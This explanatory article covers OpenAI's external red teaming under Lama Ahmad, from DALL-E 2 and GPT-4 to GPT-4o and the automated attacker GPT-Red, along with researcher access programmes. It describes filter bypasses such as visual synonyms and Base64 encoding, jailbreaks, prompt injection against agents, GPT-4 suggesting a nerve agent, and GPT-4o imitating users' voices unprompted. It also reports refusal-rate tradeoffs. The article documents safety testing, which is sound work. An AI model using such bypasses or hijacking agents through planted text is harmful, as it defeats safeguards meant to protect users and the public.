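# Lama Ahmad on external red teaming and researcher access at OpenAI

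## Lama Ahmad's role and OpenAI's first external tests, from DALL-E 2 to GPT-4

Lama Ahmad runs much of OpenAI's work with outside experts who test AI systems for dangers. The best-known part of that work is external red teaming, in which people outside the developer try to make a new system produce harmful or false output, usually before its public release, and report what they find. OpenAI first did this in 2022 for DALL-E 2, which generates images from written descriptions. It later used more than twice as many testers for GPT-4, the language model it released in March 2023.

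Ahmad was a policy researcher at OpenAI when the public broadcaster KQED interviewed her about DALL-E for *'The Cat Is Out of the Bag'*, around the time the company dropped its waiting list for the program. According to OpenAI's *Red Teaming AI Systems* (2024), a summary of a talk she gave that March, she led the company's red teaming, its third-party assessment and auditing, its Researcher Access Program for outside academics, and its projects for gathering public input. In September 2026, Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) described her as the head of OpenAI's work with external safety experts. Two months later her title was "frontier assurances lead", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a report on a scheme that places outside assessors inside the company.

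Bylines and credits only partly show how much of this work was Ahmad's own. "DALL-E 2 Preview: Risks and Limitations", which OpenAI published with that system, lists her second of five authors, after Pamela Mishkin. OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4 credits her as lead of the programme for expert red teaming and adversarial testing, in which dozens of outsiders did the testing. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), the company's white paper on the subject, lists her first of four authors and thanks four more colleagues for their work on red teaming and evaluations at several launches. In her 2024 talk, Ahmad called red teaming a "full stack policy challenge", meaning that it takes several teams with different expertise.

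### What red teaming means

Red teaming came to AI from cybersecurity, where a company has a "red team" attack its own network to find weaknesses before a real intruder does. Nobody needs to break into an AI model to get a harmful result, since a person who types an ordinary sentence may get back instructions for a crime or a confident but false claim about a medicine.

OpenAI therefore uses the term "red teaming" broadly. Its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), a submission to the US government's standards agency, describes a structured search for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure, including cases in which a harmless request leads to a harmful answer. In a footnote to its *GPT-4 System Card*, the company acknowledged that it also made ample use of stress testing and boundary testing, which look for odd cases where a system fails. It wanted clearer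 terms to avoid "false assurances", but the old name remained in use.

A system is a model (the trained network) together with everything around it, such as the interface, the tools the model can use, and the filters on its inputs and outputs. Mitigations, which are measures that reduce risk, can apply to the model or to the rest of the system. OpenAI can train a model to refuse a request, or it can leave the model unchanged and block certain words before they reach it. It sometimes red-teams a new product that contains no new model, because new ways of using an old model bring new risks. After the tests, it publishes a system card describing the risks, tests and mitigations. OpenAI gave one practical reason for publishing, which is that developers who build products on its models should know what the testers found before they run their own tests.

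A company's internal red team can start early and work on things the company will not show outsiders for legal or commercial reasons. External testers bring knowledge that an AI lab may lack, such as regional politics or medical practice, and have less stake in a good result. Ahmad and colleagues write that independent experts reduce "real or perceived conflicts of interest", but some conflict remains because the company still picks the testers and decides what to do about their findings.

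In manual red teaming, a person writes the prompts and judges the results. In automated red teaming, another AI model or a template produces the prompts, often in large numbers, and a classifier (a program that sorts outputs into categories) may grade the responses. Internal and external teams can use both methods. Ahmad said in 2024 that automation was becoming more useful but that human experts still caught subtler risks it might miss.

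OpenAI told the standards agency that red teaming alone cannot show how probable a harmful output is or how severe the harm would be. A tester who gets one forbidden picture out of an image generator has shown that it can happen, but estimating how often it will happen among millions of users requires other kinds of measurement.

### DALL-E 2

OpenAI had made preliminary risk assessments of GPT-3, a text model, and Codex, a coding model, but it began external red teaming of major launches with DALL-E 2. In February 2022, before the release, it invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). Ahmad told KQED that the company had worked with people from universities and civil society organisations. They covered areas including disinformation, bias, violent content and harmful imagery involving children.

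OpenAI agreed to one of the red team's main suggestions, which was to give access only to trusted users at first. The initial group was about 400 people, a mix of employees, board members, academics and artists, and none of them could use the images commercially. This was a change from GPT-3, when the company had let vetted businesses build commercial products while scholars were still testing the model for bias. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, had conceded to Vox a year earlier that perhaps this practice should change.

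The testers influenced how OpenAI released DALL-E 2, but the decision whether to release it also depended on other pressures. Miles Brundage, then head of policy research, who co-wrote the risk document with four others, said that some researchers there were keen to release the model because they saw others catching up.

In her 2024 talk, Ahmad gave visual synonyms as an example of the failures red teaming finds. A text filter rejects requests that contain forbidden terms, but the image model has learned what things look like, so a user can get around the filter by describing something that looks similar. The *DALL·E 3 System Card*, which covers DALL-E 2's successor, gives the example of asking for "red liquid", which contains no banned words, to get a picture that looks like blood.

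In the 2022 campaign, red teamers used visual synonyms to get past the defences against sexually explicit images. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI strengthened those defences before deploying the system, but they don't describe the changes. No such fix could probably be final, because users can try another phrase when one is banned. Bans can also block harmless requests. Banning "red liquid" as a substitute for blood, for example, would also stop people who want a picture of tomato soup. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) says the company had improved its text filters again by May 2022, when early users had made over three million images.

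An alternative is to keep the unwanted material out of the training data so that the model never learns to draw it, but this also has a drawback. When OpenAI's researchers tried to filter out sexual images, partly because such images disproportionately harm women, DALL-E 2 began to produce fewer pictures of women in general.

With inpainting, the user selects part of an existing picture and describes what should be there instead, and the model redraws that part to match the rest. This raised a different problem, because a harmless prompt can become harmful when combined with a real photograph. For example, someone could take a news photograph of a public building and ask for "thick smoke" above the roof, and a filter that reads only the text would miss the harm. Ahmad and colleagues give inpainting as an example of a new form of interaction that suits external testing, because testers can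 explore a feature that has no reliable benchmark yet. In her talk, Ahmad added that inpainting needs both qualitative and quantitative assessment.

As a safeguard, OpenAI barred users from uploading any images of people. Ahmad told KQED that this was "a concerted effort" against misinformation about people. She did not trace the rule to a particular red-team finding, but she said outside researchers had helped develop the mitigations and check that they worked. The rule prevents a large class of fakes, but not ones like the smoke above the building.

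OpenAI released DALL-E 2 with some faults it already knew about. Its risk document included the model's pictures of lawyers and flight attendants as examples of gender and racial bias. OpenAI addressed this only during the limited release, with a new technique applied to the system rather than the model. The technique made the people in the pictures more varied when a prompt such as "firefighter" gave no race or gender. In an internal evaluation, users were then 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds, according to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*.

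Hany Farid, an expert on faked images at the University of California, Berkeley, appeared on the same KQED programme as Ahmad. He thought OpenAI had been thoughtful but doubted how much that mattered. Stable Diffusion, a rival image generator with open code, had come out without guardrails shortly after DALL-E 2, and his laboratory needed about an hour to get it running. This is a fair objection, and better testing at OpenAI would not answer it, because a red team can improve only the product it tests.

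### GPT-4

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI began recruiting outside experts the same month. It engaged more than 50, in fields including chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, disinformation, fairness, economics, law, education, healthcare and alignment (research on making AI systems do what people intend). Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of them for *OpenAI's red team*, a Financial Times article. The campaign lasted six months. Each tester put in between 10 and 40 hours, and most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour. For 50 people, this comes to between 500 and 2,000 hours, or at most about one person's working year, which is not very much for testing a general-purpose model across a dozen fields.

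The testers worked on several versions of GPT-4. One was GPT-4-early, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions but given only minimal safety mitigations. Others had mitigations still under development and were forerunners of GPT-4-launch, the version OpenAI released to the public. The company's analysis left out the base model, which has learned only to predict the next word, because subject-matter experts found it hard to use. OpenAI describes the work as a loop in which it guessed which areas were most dangerous, had the experts test them, adjusted the guess, added mitigations and tested again.

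GPT-4-early was somewhat useful for planning attacks and finding websites that sell illegal goods. Combined with outside data, GPT-4 could also be used to try to identify private individuals. In cybersecurity, the model was not vastly better than its predecessors, though it might make some steps of an attack cheaper, such as tricking people into giving up access. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, made a preliminary check of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet.

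The most alarming story in the press came from Andrew White, a chemical engineering professor at the University of Rochester. He got GPT-4 to suggest a new nerve agent. He then connected the model to plug-ins that gave it scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and it found a place that could make the compound. GPT-4 needed the directory to find a manufacturer, so that result is a finding about the whole system, while the suggested compound is a finding about the model itself. Murgia mentions no attempt to make the compound, so the test left open whether it would work. White thought the model would help everyone do chemistry faster, including dangerous chemistry.

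OpenAI removed some erotic text from the training data and trained the model to refuse direct requests for illicit advice. It also made the model less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get around refusals, and trained new classifiers to help spot abuse once the model was in use. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, who examined how the model might help in a cyberattack on military systems, had not expected its instructions to be so detailed at the start, but she and other security testers found the answers considerably safer as the months went on. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University thought the company had done well at removing overt toxicity. OpenAI, however, called its mitigations "limited" and, in some cases, "brittle".

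OpenAI launched plug-ins for ChatGPT soon after GPT-4 came out, and said it had tested them first. Plug-ins worried nearly everyone who spoke to the newspaper. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher on the red team, wanted much more robust evaluations before a model could act on the internet. Heather Frase of Georgetown University, who had tested whether GPT-4 could aid crimes, argued that testing has to continue after release because "things behave differently once they're actually in use".

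Bias was harder to fix than overt toxicity. Roya Pakzad, a technology and human rights researcher, wrote prompts in English and Farsi and found stereotypes about marginalised communities even in later versions of the model. The model also invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi than in English. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi and the only African on the team, got prejudiced answers when he asked about particular groups.

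Pakzad's comparison required a team that could work in more than English, but OpenAI admitted that most of its testers had ties to English-speaking Western countries. They also tended to have advanced degrees or industry experience. The company thought these backgrounds had probably influenced which risks the testers looked for and how they judged them. Later in 2023, when OpenAI sought applicants for the Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of testers, its criteria included geographic diversity and fluency in more than one language.

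## How outside experts and researchers get access

Outsiders can examine OpenAI's models in two main ways. They can test for the company, which may give them access to a model well before its release but also sets the task and usually asks them to keep the details confidential. They can also study released models independently and publish their own results, but with much less access. OpenAI has run the Red Teaming Network for recruited testers and the Researcher Access Program, which helps independent researchers with their costs.

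### The Red Teaming Network

After recruiting separately for DALL-E 2 and GPT-4, OpenAI put out an open call for the Network in September 2023. It listed 26 fields of interest, including chemistry, biology, cybersecurity, anthropology, child safety, finance, linguistics and steganography (hiding messages inside other material).

Applicants had to show expertise in a relevant field, be committed to AI safety and have no conflicts of interest. They did not need technical ability or experience with language models. OpenAI also wanted people from underrepresented groups. It selected members on a rolling basis until 1 December 2023 and aimed to answer every applicant by the end of that year.

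Members are not guaranteed work. OpenAI contacts those whose expertise suits a particular project and agrees the hours with each person. Projects may involve a new model or one already in use. OpenAI told applicants that even five hours in a year would be valuable. It pays members for their time on projects, but its call for applicants gave no rate. Some of its testers decline payment, according to Sherwood News' *The crash test dummies for new AI models*. Members can continue to publish their own research, but their project work is covered by a non-disclosure agreement and may stay confidential indefinitely, apart from what OpenAI chooses to publish in its system cards and blog posts.

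A company that recruits experts separately for each launch has to find and vet them when the model is already due for testing. With a standing pool, it can put a narrow question to the right expert early in development and go back to the same person after release. Members can also discuss methods and findings between projects. But the same people may keep looking for the same faults. OpenAI seems to have expected this, because it promised to emphasise new perspectives in later campaigns. That is harder if nobody new can join, and in June 2026 OpenAI still listed applications as closed since December 2023.

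OpenAI also recruited testers for its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), inviting people from a vetted list of biology red teamers and taking new applications. It offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single jailbreaking prompt that got the model to answer all five of the program's biological safety questions.

### What the testers worked on

One tester told Sherwood News about spending three months testing GPT-4o, a model that handles speech and images as well as text. A new version arrived every few weeks, five or six in all, with specific functions to try. This tester and another of the four people interviewed asked to remain anonymous because of the non-disclosure agreement.

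Torin van den Bulk, of the security company ControlPlane, tested GPT-4o and three later products. According to ControlPlane's *OpenAI*, a case study that links this work to the Network, he began with live access to checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during its training. The safeguards changed as the testing went on. For o3-mini, a small reasoning model, red teamers saw answers from unnamed checkpoints next to those from older models and judged which were safer. For Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, they worked on a simulated desktop with spoofed emails and malicious web pages. They attacked mock-up websites and accounts, so successful attacks hurt nobody.

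This is much more access than an ordinary customer gets, although neither account mentions access to a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) or its training data. ControlPlane also credits red teaming with large safety improvements. But it sells security services and took its figures from OpenAI's system cards, so it is a better source on what testers could use than on how much they improved safety.

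Most of the testers who spoke to Sherwood News thought the process was robust and that OpenAI acted on their feedback. One who had worked on GPT-4 described the staff in charge as "a bunch of very busy people trying to do infinite work". The agreements still make such accounts hard to check, and readers of a system card usually can't ask a tester what OpenAI left out.

### The Researcher Access Program

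An independent researcher normally reaches OpenAI's models through its API, or application programming interface. The researcher's own software sends prompts to the model and collects the answers, which makes it practical to ask thousands of questions and score the results. OpenAI charges by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. API credits are prepaid use of this service, so a researcher who receives a grant of them gets an account balance rather than cash.

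A grant is worth up to $1,000. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants must belong to an academic institution, another research organisation or a nonprofit that does research, in a country where the API is available. The company particularly wants applications from researchers with little money. It checks that each proposal is relevant and fits the programme's priorities, and that the applicant is genuine.

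OpenAI lists research topics on its grants portal and its *Researcher Access Program application* page. Both lists include alignment, fairness, effects on society and the potential for misuse, with red teaming methods listed under misuse. The portal also lists robustness and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), and the application page adds economic effects and the ways people interact with AI. OpenAI also welcomes proposals on other topics through the portal.

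OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December, and credits arrive four to six weeks after a decision. A researcher who applies in April may not receive them until July or August. The credits expire after a year. OpenAI does not extend them or transfer them to a new university, but researchers can apply again.

As of November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists standard prices per million tokens of $8 for input and $40 for output with GPT-6.2 Astra, and $2 and $10 with GPT-6.2 Sol. A 1,000-token question with a 1,000-token answer therefore costs $0.048 with Astra ($0.008 + $0.04) and $0.012 with Sol ($0.002 + $0.01).

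| What $1,000 buys | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Input only | 1,000 ÷ 8 = 125 million tokens | 1,000 ÷ 2 = 500 million tokens |
| Output only | 1,000 ÷ 40 = 25 million tokens | 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 million tokens |
| Exchanges of 1,000 tokens each way | 1,000 ÷ 0.048 ≈ 20,800 | 1,000 ÷ 0.012 ≈ 83,300 |

The grant is enough for a respectable study of short answers. A researcher could ask Astra 500 questions in ten languages, four times each, for $960. Studying agents costs more because they read and write far more. If one run of a task takes in a million tokens and produces 50,000, it costs $10 ($8 for input and $2 for output), so the grant pays for 100 runs. Discounts for repeated input would pay for somewhat more.

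The credits work only on publicly available models and don't give access to unreleased versions, weights or internal data. This makes it hard for researchers to study how the models work "mechanistically", as the portal invites them to do. Most new grantees also can't fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on their own examples. In May 2026 OpenAI closed self-service fine-tuning to organisations that had not used it before, and it will stop new jobs for everyone else in January 2027. This matters for safety research because several earlier studies used fine-tuning through company APIs to remove a model's safeguards without detection.

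OpenAI may also retire a model in the middle of a project. It normally promises six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but a grant lasts twelve months. GPT-5 and the reasoning model o3 are due to shut down on 11 December 2026, and GPT-4o in January 2027. Researchers partway through a comparison on one of these models will have to finish before it shuts down or start again on another.

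*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), an alignment study, acknowledges API credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its researchers used the credits to generate synthetic data and to have language models judge their results, so OpenAI's models were research tools. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), a study of how scientists use AI models, acknowledges "OpenAI Research Credits". Neither paper mentions the Researcher Access Program, and the credits may have been granted some other way.

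OpenAI changed the programme and reopened it in February 2025, and it is still open in late 2026. *After the Award*, a September 2026 study of academic access to advanced AI, included it in a survey that left out schemes whose deadlines had passed. Grants may once have been larger. In a thread titled *Researcher Access Program application* on OpenAI's developer forum, one applicant reported an award of $5,000. The applicant said that the credits had not arrived, the programme's email address was about to close, and the help button produced only an AI-generated answer. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that the programme is thinly staffed.

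Ahmad ran the programme in early 2024, but OpenAI does not seem to have said publicly who runs it or the Network in late 2026.

### Who decides what outsiders may look for

The credits subsidize access that anyone with a payment card can buy, so a researcher whose application fails misses out on $1,000 at most. But if OpenAI suspends a researcher's account, the researcher may be unable to continue at all, which gives the company some influence even over people it has never recruited.

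Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) made this objection early and in the most detail, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. The 23 authors pointed out that the main AI companies' terms of service prohibited much of what safety researchers do, such as jailbreaking a model or making it produce hate speech. The companies could close researchers' accounts or even sue them. As far as the authors knew, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public interest research, Midjourney most often. Researchers who fear these penalties may choose a less sensitive subject or share a finding only with friends.

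They did not think applying for official access solved the problem. They reported a "strong impression" that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into its programmes, and said that applicants without connections might never hear back. The company could end up with testers who share its outlook. This would distort the results even if OpenAI suppressed no findings, because some questions would go unasked.

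The paper's evidence comes largely from informal discussions with colleagues, and it withholds the details of most suspensions to protect people. It acknowledges that OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly, and that the sample leaves out anyone the rules deterred altogether, so it could understate the problem as easily as exaggerate it. The paper does not compare what chosen and unchosen testers find, which would be the most direct test of the objection. Still, the conflict of interest is plain enough, and some of the paid testers see it too. Leonard Tang, who co-founded Haize Labs, a testing company that OpenAI paid for work on GPT-4o, told Sherwood News that models need a tester "totally divorced from any sort of conflict of interest".

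Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two voluntary promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue good-faith researchers who follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Those rules could require a researcher to report a flaw promptly and keep the details confidential, usually for 90 days. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would try not to penalise such researchers' accounts and would restore any it had wrongly suspended.

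Criminals might call themselves researchers, so the paper proposed that legal protection depend on what people did, not on who they said they were, and that it exclude anyone who broke the law or the disclosure rules. This works fairly well for lawsuits, where a court can look back at the evidence, but less well for account suspensions, because a company that sees someone asking about nerve agents has to decide quickly whether to cut them off. The paper acknowledged that telling researchers from criminals was the hard part. It suggested that universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance, or that an independent reviewer hear appeals afterwards.

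Before the paper came out, OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its existing safe harbour for security research to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". That put it ahead of most of its competitors, although the authors thought the scope was still ambiguous. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a summary that accompanied an open letter on the proposal, named only Cohere as another exception among the companies it examined.

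The OpenAI FAQ now promises every applicant for credits an email after the review, which would resolve the complaint about silence if OpenAI keeps the promise. In March 2026, OpenAI also began paying members of the public for reports of certain safety flaws, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that hijacks a user's AI agent (OpenAI, 2026). The attack must work at least half the time to qualify. The public program excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns for them. A researcher who found stereotypes in the model's Farsi answers would probably earn nothing.

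OpenAI (2026) also set up a Safety Fellowship for outside researchers, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Fellows receive a stipend, API credits and mentoring. According to Dawan Africa's *OpenAI announces safety fellowship to advance AI alignment and robustness*, they have no access to OpenAI's internal systems and work mainly with public APIs and open-source models.

These schemes give outsiders more money and more places to report a flaw, but OpenAI still selects the participants and sets the scope. The published rules of the Researcher Access Program don't include the independent reviewer that Longpre and colleagues wanted. Grantees must follow the same usage policies as other customers, and on its portal OpenAI directs any grantee it suspends over safety research to appeal through its own help centre.

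## How to plan an external red teaming campaign and use its findings

OpenAI's white paper by Ahmad and colleagues is mainly a guide to planning a campaign, meaning one red teaming effort with a set scope. The company decides what it wants to learn, picks the testers and chooses which version of the model they will use. It gives them instructions, an interface and a format for their reports. Afterwards it turns their findings into tests it can rerun on later models.

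The campaign for GPT-4o's voice feature is a useful example because OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes it phase by phase. Outside experts tested the model from early March to late June 2024.

According to OpenAI's summary of her talk that March, Ahmad said red teaming starts while a model is still an idea and has to continue throughout its development. This is part of what she meant by a "full stack policy challenge".

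### Deciding what to test

The white paper gives four purposes for external red teaming. Testers can discover unexpected risks, check whether people can get around existing mitigations, and supply knowledge the company lacks. For example, scientists helped assess how well the o1 reasoning models wrote protocols for biology experiments. The fourth purpose is independence, since outsiders' views make a risk assessment easier to trust.

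A single test rarely serves all four purposes equally well. A search for unexpected risks needs loose instructions and often an early version of the model, while a test of mitigations needs a version close to the finished product.

Before choosing testers, OpenAI's staff do threat modelling, which means working out what could go wrong and which dangers to test first. They look at early test results, areas where they expect the model to have improved, past trouble with content policies, and how people will probably use the product. Ideally, they answer the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" for each area of testing.

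For a voice model, one answer is that a criminal could upload a recording of someone, ask the model to speak in that voice, and defraud the person's relatives. OpenAI already knew of this danger from Voice Engine, its earlier speech generator. The question ends with "or what" because a model can also cause trouble when nobody is trying to misuse it.

The paper's appendix suggests starting questions for each area. In law and medicine, testers might ask whether a new model has become overconfident or invents more citations. In the natural sciences, they might ask whether the model makes dangerous work faster, cheaper, or possible with less expertise. OpenAI's staff usually set the first priorities because they have seen the early results, and the outside experts then narrow or widen them.

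### Choosing the testers

A company chooses testers based on the areas it wants to test. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized natural science, cybersecurity, and the model's ability to act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, people with experience of misinformation and biased imagery were more useful. The paper also recommends considering testers' education, age, gender, location, and languages. A company can hire individuals, work with academic groups or specialist firms, or hold a public contest with prizes.

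More than 100 people tested GPT-4o. Together they spoke 45 languages, had backgrounds in 29 countries, and reported expertise in fields from physics to child safety. The group that tested GPT-4 was much narrower, and most of its members had ties to English-speaking Western countries. Breadth probably mattered more for GPT-4o because a voice model has to handle a speaker's accent as well as their words.

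### Choosing the version of the model

Ahmad and colleagues compare four kinds of access:

| What testers get | What they can learn | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model without mitigations | What the model can do before safety work, in time to inform the first rounds of further training | Hard to use, may not show its full abilities, and may need separate technical support; says little about the safety of the final product |
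| Unreleased model with some mitigations | Whether it refuses harmful requests, and which abilities the further training has added | Still not as safe as the version the public will get |
| Unreleased model with model and system mitigations | Whether filters and other safeguards around the model work | May lack the monitoring and policy enforcement of the real product |
| Released product | How the whole system holds up, including its tools, monitoring and enforcement | Users already have it, so any harm may have begun |

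The main trade-off in choosing which version to test is between realistic findings and time to act on them. Testers who attack an early version may report many failures that the next version no longer has. If the company waits for the finished product, testers find failures that are present in that product, but the company has less time to fix them. The paper says deeper access could help with interpretability research and with measuring a model's full capabilities, but it treats these four kinds of access as enough for red teaming a product.

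For GPT-4o, OpenAI moved from early versions to something close to the real product in four phases:

- In phase 1, ten testers worked on early checkpoints that handled audio and text. Each conversation was a single prompt and answer.
- In phase 2, thirty testers used checkpoints with early safety mitigations. They could add images and have longer conversations.
- In phase 3, sixty-five testers tried improved mitigations on checkpoints and release candidates that could also produce images.
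- In phase 4, sixty-five testers used the final candidates in the iPhone app, where they could talk in real time and show the model video.

The four groups add up to 170, so if the total was only slightly above 100, many testers must have taken part in more than one phase. Starting with ten people also limited the effort spent on versions OpenAI was about to replace. In the last phase, testers had nearly the same experience as ordinary users while OpenAI was still preparing the voice mode.

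### Instructions, interface and records

OpenAI's instructions to testers can describe the model, its known limits, its safeguards and the areas to focus on. In exploratory work, testers get broad instructions and follow their own ideas. In more structured work, they get a particular threat to test and a set way to present the results.

The interface also affects what red teamers find. API access suits bulk testing. The consumer product shows how people will encounter the model, and a specialised feedback platform can show several answers to the same prompt side by side. GPT-4o's testers used an internal tool for three phases before moving to the app.

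A typical report contains the prompt, the model's answer, the type of risk, a severity rating and the tester's reasons for that rating. The reasons matter because two experts can disagree about how dangerous the same answer is. The white paper acknowledges that reports will have to include more as conversations get longer and models use more tools. Text alone would not capture what GPT-4o did wrong, for instance, because the problem was in the sound.

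### How GPT-4o imitated its users

In rare cases, GPT-4o began to speak in a voice like the user's without being asked. In one recording, described by the technology site The Decoder, it shouted "No!" and then continued in a voice similar to the tester's. The white paper lists this as a newly discovered risk. It was also a product fault, since the assistant should keep the voice it started with.

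OpenAI responded by training the model on examples in the approved voices, which it had made with actors. It also built a classifier that checks the output as the model produces it and stops the conversation if the voice is wrong.

OpenAI measured the classifier's recall, the share of real deviations it catches, and its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. Recall was 1.0, so the classifier caught every meaningful deviation in the company's internal test. Precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so about one alarm in 25 and one in 20, respectively, were false alarms, which cut off conversations needlessly.

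These are good results, though the company chose the test examples and decided which deviations were meaningful. Precision also depends on how common imitation is in the test. If it is much rarer in ordinary use, a larger share of the alarms there will be false. The tendency to imitate also remained in the model, so users' protection depends on the classifier continuing to work.

### Turning findings into automated evaluations

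After a campaign, OpenAI staff check whether a company policy covers each of the testers' examples and, if so, whether the output broke it. If no policy applies, they can write a new one or change how they want the model to behave. If testers and the company disagree about what is acceptable, the company decides at this stage.

The next step is to build an automated evaluation, which is a fixed set of inputs with automatic scoring. A language model writes many variations on the testers' prompts, and a classifier scores the results. Human red teaming is expensive, so the paper describes this reuse as critical to getting enough value from the testers' work.

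Testers of DALL-E 3 found gaps involving misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts, using some of the testers' prompts as seeds. In ChatGPT, a language model rewrites the user's request before DALL-E 3 draws it, so a GPT-4 classifier checked whether that model had refused each bad request or made it safe.

Testers also found that they could get pictures of public figures by hinting at who they were. In its system card, OpenAI reports a test with 500 requests for public figures, all written by GPT-4. An early version of DALL-E 3 produced public figures in 2.5% of the images, and the launch version produced none. But this test missed some failures. When OpenAI ran the launch version on 500 difficult prompts from its early users, about 0.7% still resulted in public figures, 62.8% were refused, and the rest led to other images.

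Prompts or images from red teamers can also be too easy. The same system card compares versions of a classifier for sexual images by AUC, a score on which 50 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect. The baseline version scored 98.4 on a red-team test set but only 63.7 on images from early users. Better training data and tuning raised the early-user score to 85.1. If OpenAI had relied only on the red-team set, it might have thought the classifier was nearly finished.

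A finding can also lead to new research. GPT-4's testers discovered that it could read and write text in Base64, a standard code that represents data with 64 ordinary characters. Anyone can decode Base64, but people can't read it at a glance and simple word filters miss the words it encodes. OpenAI then studied whether the model could encrypt or compress a text so that another model could recover it.

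In 2024, Ahmad's audience asked how to keep models useful in fields such as healthcare, where ordinary questions can sound dangerous. She replied that red teaming is a tool for measuring risks over time, not a definitive solution. Automated evaluations make this measurement possible because OpenAI can give successive models the same inputs.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), on the model's image generator, gives an idea of the balance Ahmad had in mind. OpenAI reran the prompts from external red teaming under two sets of safeguards. When the system only blocked bad prompts and images, 4.5% of results were unsafe and it wrongly refused 5.9% of acceptable requests. When the chat model could also refuse requests, unsafe results fell to 2.9%, but wrongful refusals rose to 14.4%. The evaluation measures this tradeoff, but someone still has to decide whether the drop in unsafe results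 justifies the extra wrongful refusals.

Reusing old tests carries a risk, because they may replace the search for new problems. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI (2025) used evaluations from two recent campaigns instead of direct human red teaming, explaining that models were still far from perfect scores on them. One set consisted of attacks developed against o3-mini. GPT-4.5 avoided unsafe answers on 51% of these attacks, GPT-4o on 50%, o1 on 63% and o3-mini on 26%. OpenAI noted that it expected o3-mini's low score because testers had tailored the attacks to that model. GPT-4.5's score therefore probably overstates its safety, since nobody had tailored the attacks to its weaknesses.

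### Automated red teaming by 2026

An automated red teamer invents new attacks, unlike an automated evaluation, which repeats fixed inputs. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), which announced the white paper, says that earlier systems tended to repeat known tricks or produce new ones that failed. In a companion study, OpenAI had a language model suggest goals for attacks and trained a second model to achieve them. It rewarded the second model for succeeding and also for trying attacks that differed from its past attempts.

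OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a much stronger system. GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, which hijacks a model through planted text. OpenAI trained it against a group of defending models, rewarding GPT-Red for making them fail and the defenders for resisting while still finishing their tasks. GPT-Red had to find better attacks as the defenders improved.

GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios that were not part of its training, compared with 13% for human red teamers. After practising on a simulation, it also got a live vending machine agent in OpenAI's office to slash prices and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red co-creator Dylan Hunn said it was better than human red teamers at pinpointing an attack that succeeds, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

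OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On its hardest test of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the best model OpenAI had deployed four months earlier. For the same release, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 GPU, or about a month on a thousand of them, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. OpenAI planned to continue automated red teaming for as long as the model was in use.

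This has changed the division of labour between people and machines since 2024, when Ahmad said that human experts were still needed for subtler risks. Machines are now clearly better at finding prompt injection attacks that work, and an early version of GPT-Red discovered a new class of them. But OpenAI had to specify in advance what the attacker could control and what counted as success. People still seem better at noticing harms that nobody has defined yet, as GPT-4o's testers did when the model imitated a user's voice. OpenAI continues to use human and third-party red teams alongside GPT-Red.

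### Limits and criticisms

The white paper describes several weaknesses of external red teaming. A campaign tests a model at one moment, and the product may change soon afterwards. Smaller organisations may not be able to afford it. Testers who work with violent or hateful material can suffer psychological harm, especially if they belong to a group it targets, so the paper calls for mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. A new jailbreak can help criminals if it leaks. Early access can also give testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business. As models become more expert, fewer people know enough to judge whether an answer is dangerous.

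*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), the best-known academic critique, came out ten months before the white paper. It examined six exercises, including those for GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. All six found harmful or risky behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. Public reports often left it unclear whether the developer had fixed the problems. Testers with little time tended to repeat whichever attack was easiest, so risks that were harder to test could be missed.

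The researchers concluded that treating red teaming as an answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater". They also acknowledged that in every case it had revealed behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to miss, and that companies may do useful work they don't disclose. The release of all six models is only weak evidence against red teaming, since mitigations may have made them safe enough to release. DALL-E 2, which was not among the six, shows that testers can at least influence how a company releases a product. The stronger criticism is that outsiders can't tell which fixes worked.

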